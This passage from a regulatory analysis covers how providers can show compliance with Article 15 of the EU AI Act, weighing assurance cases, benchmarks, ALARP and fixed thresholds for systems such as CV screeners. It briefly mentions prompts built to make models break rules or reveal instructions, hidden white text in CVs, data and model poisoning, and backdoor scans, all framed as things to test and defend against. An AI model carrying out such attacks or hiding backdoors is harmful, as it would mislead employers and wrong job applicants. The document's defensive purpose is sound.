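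Their diagram also includes counterclaims, which are reasons why the argument might fail. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to models that translate computer code and models that process ordinary language. In the code example, tests check that a translated program still does the same thing as the original, and the counterclaim is that an attacker could exploit unusual cases the tests don't cover. Momcilovic and colleagues expect some attacks to succeed, so the provider has to revise the assurance case as new attacks appear. Both papers give worked examples but do not measure whether writing an assurance case makes a system more robust.

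An assurance case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people writing it already assumed that the aircraft was safe. They had also left more than 40% of the listed hazards open. A provider writing a case for its own product is tempted to make the same assumption, so it should have someone with no stake in the sale look for counterclaims.

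### Turning Article 15 into a list of checks

Several research groups have tried to give providers something more concrete than the Act's wording. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the Act into benchmarks for language models and ran them on 12 models. To test robustness, they reworded questions, added spelling mistakes or changed the dialect, and checked whether the answers stayed consistent. To test cybersecurity, they used hand-written prompts designed to make a model break its rules or reveal its instructions.

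The combined scores for robustness and safety ranged from 0.40 to 0.83 out of 1. These models are now obsolete, but the method's limits would also apply to newer ones. The combined score is an average, so it can hide poor resistance to attack, although Guldimann and colleagues also report the two parts separately. The attacks were fixed, so the scores may overstate resistance to an attacker who adapts. All 12 models got full marks for protecting personal data because the test could not detect memorised data in any of them, which may mean that the test was too easy.

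The benchmarks also test the model alone. They would not reveal a broken file reader, and they can't show whether a backup works.

Buscemi and colleagues cover the whole system. They divide the Act's requirements into 48 smaller ones and match them with 66 activities. Each activity is either a test of the system's behaviour or a control, such as a document or procedure. Only 13 are tests, and five of those concern Article 15: stress testing, drift detection, deliberately causing faults, red-teaming, and checking whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Two controls cover backup components and handover to a person. Data poisoning is not among these seven checks, although the data-governance part calls for records of where data came from and how they changed.

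Deliberately causing faults could expose the missing column if a tester thinks to try two-column CVs. But Buscemi and colleagues set no pass marks and leave out functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508, which have the most developed methods for assessing backups.

A case study applied the framework to a system at the Swedish lorry maker Scania that looks for cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Scania's engineers had tested the system under heavy simulated traffic and with artificial attacks, and uncertain detections went to a person. For a backup, the case study only recommends that the system switch to simpler rules if the model fails. It omits the test that causes faults on purpose and gives no detection rates. The framework helped to organise the evidence, but the case study doesn't show how robust the system is.

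Punzi and colleagues wrote their list with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for recruitment systems that use another company's language model. It has 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The part on Article 15 includes 58 numbered questions, one of which mentions "white-fonting", or hiding white text in a CV. Others cover failures in a supplier's system and whether the backup can handle peak demand. Punzi and colleagues mark redundancy as "Not Legally Binding" but include five questions about it.

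Punzi and colleagues also want providers to state and justify numerical thresholds for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act contains no such numbers, so providers would have to choose their own. Writing them down in advance is still useful, because a company that has said hidden text may help at most one unsuitable applicant in 100 can't easily redefine success after a bad test. But another company could set the limit at one in five and answer the question just as completely.

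Many of the other questions are about whether a measure exists, so a provider that has a protocol against hidden text can answer yes even if the protocol fails half the time. The provider may also be unable to answer some questions, because the model's supplier can give customers a shorter version of the technical documentation it must give the authorities. The Act provides for voluntary template contract terms to help with this, but Punzi and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office has not published any. They have not yet tested the list of questions with companies, so it is unclear whether it improves a screener or mainly produces paperwork.

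### How much robustness is enough?

Article 9 requires the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those it can't remove, and finally give users the information and training they need. If two-column CVs cause errors, the provider therefore can't just warn users in the instructions instead of repairing the file reader.

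The Act also refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In engineering standards this usually means accepted good practice, not the latest research. A small company would not have to copy a method that one laboratory published last month, but it could not ignore a well-known method just because its competitors do. Following good practice may still leave a serious risk. If the best accepted defence stops only half of all hidden-text attacks, a provider that uses it has met the state of the art but must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It might have to redesign the product, for example so that it reads only the text visible on the page.

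British safety law has a more developed way to decide when to stop adding protection. Under a 1949 court ruling about a coal mine, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Engineers call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Britain's safety regulator applies the ALARP test to risks between two limits. It generally considers a risk of death above one in 1,000 a year intolerable for workers, and a risk below one in a million a year broadly acceptable.

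Suppose a wrongful rejection costs a suitable applicant €1,000 on average, because it removes a 5% chance of a job worth €20,000 more to them than the alternative. A second file reader costs €20,000 a year and prevents 200 wrongful rejections, avoiding €200,000 of harm, so the provider should clearly add one. A third reader costs the same but prevents only four more, avoiding €4,000 of harm, so the cost is five times the benefit. British practice has no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Assessors have used ratios from about two to ten, so they could reasonably disagree about the third reader.

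It is uncertain whether European law allows this calculation. According to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, ALARP takes cost into account, whereas the EU directives of the time required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without economic considerations. Article 15(4) has similar wording, "as resilient as possible", and could require the third reader if read just as strictly. But Article 9 allows an appropriate balance between measures, and a rule that ignored cost entirely would require providers to keep adding file readers indefinitely. A court is more likely to accept some form of proportionality, though probably not a plain comparison of costs and benefits.

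ALARP also works badly for some of the harms the Act covers. Nobody can estimate the yearly probability of an attack that depends on whether someone posts a trick online. A provider also can't defend unlawful discrimination by showing that preventing it would have cost too much.

### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold would spare providers and authorities much of this argument. All makers of CV screeners would have to meet the same threshold, a small company would know what to build, and an authority could check a number instead of a written justification. Applicants would benefit too, since they don't choose which screener an employer uses. Without a fixed threshold, the provider sets one for its own product and, under internal control, also assesses whether the product meets it.

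One argument against a fixed limit is that robustness can be measured in different ways. Talluri reports that the average robustness of leading image models over several kinds of attack is 23.5 percentage points higher than their robustness to the worst kind. A limit of 60% could therefore be easy or very hard to meet, depending on which figure it applies to. As with any fixed test, providers could learn to pass it, and a limit that was demanding in one year could be trivial two years later. One limit would also not suit every use, as Tamponi and colleagues argue.

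Thresholds also require large tests. Suppose hidden text may help at most 1% of unsuitable applicants, and the provider must show this with 95% confidence. If testers try 300 CVs, the screener passes only if none of them gets through. A screener with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail that test 78% of the time. With 3,000 CVs, the test could allow up to 20 to get through, and the same screener would pass about nine times out of ten. Testing that many CVs is practical when the tests are automated, but not when a skilled person has to design each attack.

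These objections are weaker for accidents than for attacks. A damaged file does not adapt to the test, so a standard for recruitment systems could specify a set of faults and a maximum loss of accuracy for each. Some of the files could be replaced every year to stop providers training on them. For attacks, a limit makes sense only if the standard also specifies the test conditions. The results would still depend on the testers' skill, but authorities could use them to compare products much better than they could with thresholds that providers set themselves.

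### The evidence for each duty

The table covers only the duties of providers, so it omits paragraph 2 of Article 15, which is addressed to the Commission. It also omits redundancy, because that is an optional way to meet the duty on faults.

| Duty in Article 15 | Best available evidence | What it leaves unshown |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate and consistent performance (paragraph 1) | Tests of the whole system on cases with known answers, repeated after each update and on samples from actual use | Whether the level is "appropriate", and how the system treats groups with few cases |
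| Declared accuracy (paragraph 3) | Results for each kind of error and each important group of cases | Accuracy for a customer whose cases differ from the test data |
| Resilience to faults (paragraph 4) | Deliberate faults in the whole system, measured joint failures of main and backup components, and drills with the people who take over | Faults that nobody thought of, and causes that disable the backup too |
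| Control of feedback loops (paragraph 4) | Comparison with a random sample of cases that people decide without the system | The outcomes of people the system rejected earlier |
| Resilience to attack in general (paragraph 5) | Adaptive attacks on the whole system by independent testers | Whether a more skilled or patient attacker would succeed |
| Measures against data poisoning (paragraph 5) | Records of where data came from, limits on each supplier's share and, for simple models, certificates | Records that were false when they arrived, and attacks beyond the certified number |
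| Measures against model poisoning (paragraph 5) | The supplier's training records, signed files and scans for backdoors | Backdoors with triggers that the scan can't reconstruct |
| Measures against adversarial examples (paragraph 5) | Certificates for small changes and adaptive attacks for the rest | Larger or different changes that no tester tried |
| Measures against confidentiality attacks (paragraph 5) | Attempts to extract training data, and limits from differential privacy where the provider trained the model with it | Data that a better extraction method could recover |
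| Measures against model flaws (paragraph 5) | Investigation of errors found in tests and in use, with new tests after each repair | Flaws that have not yet caused a visible error |
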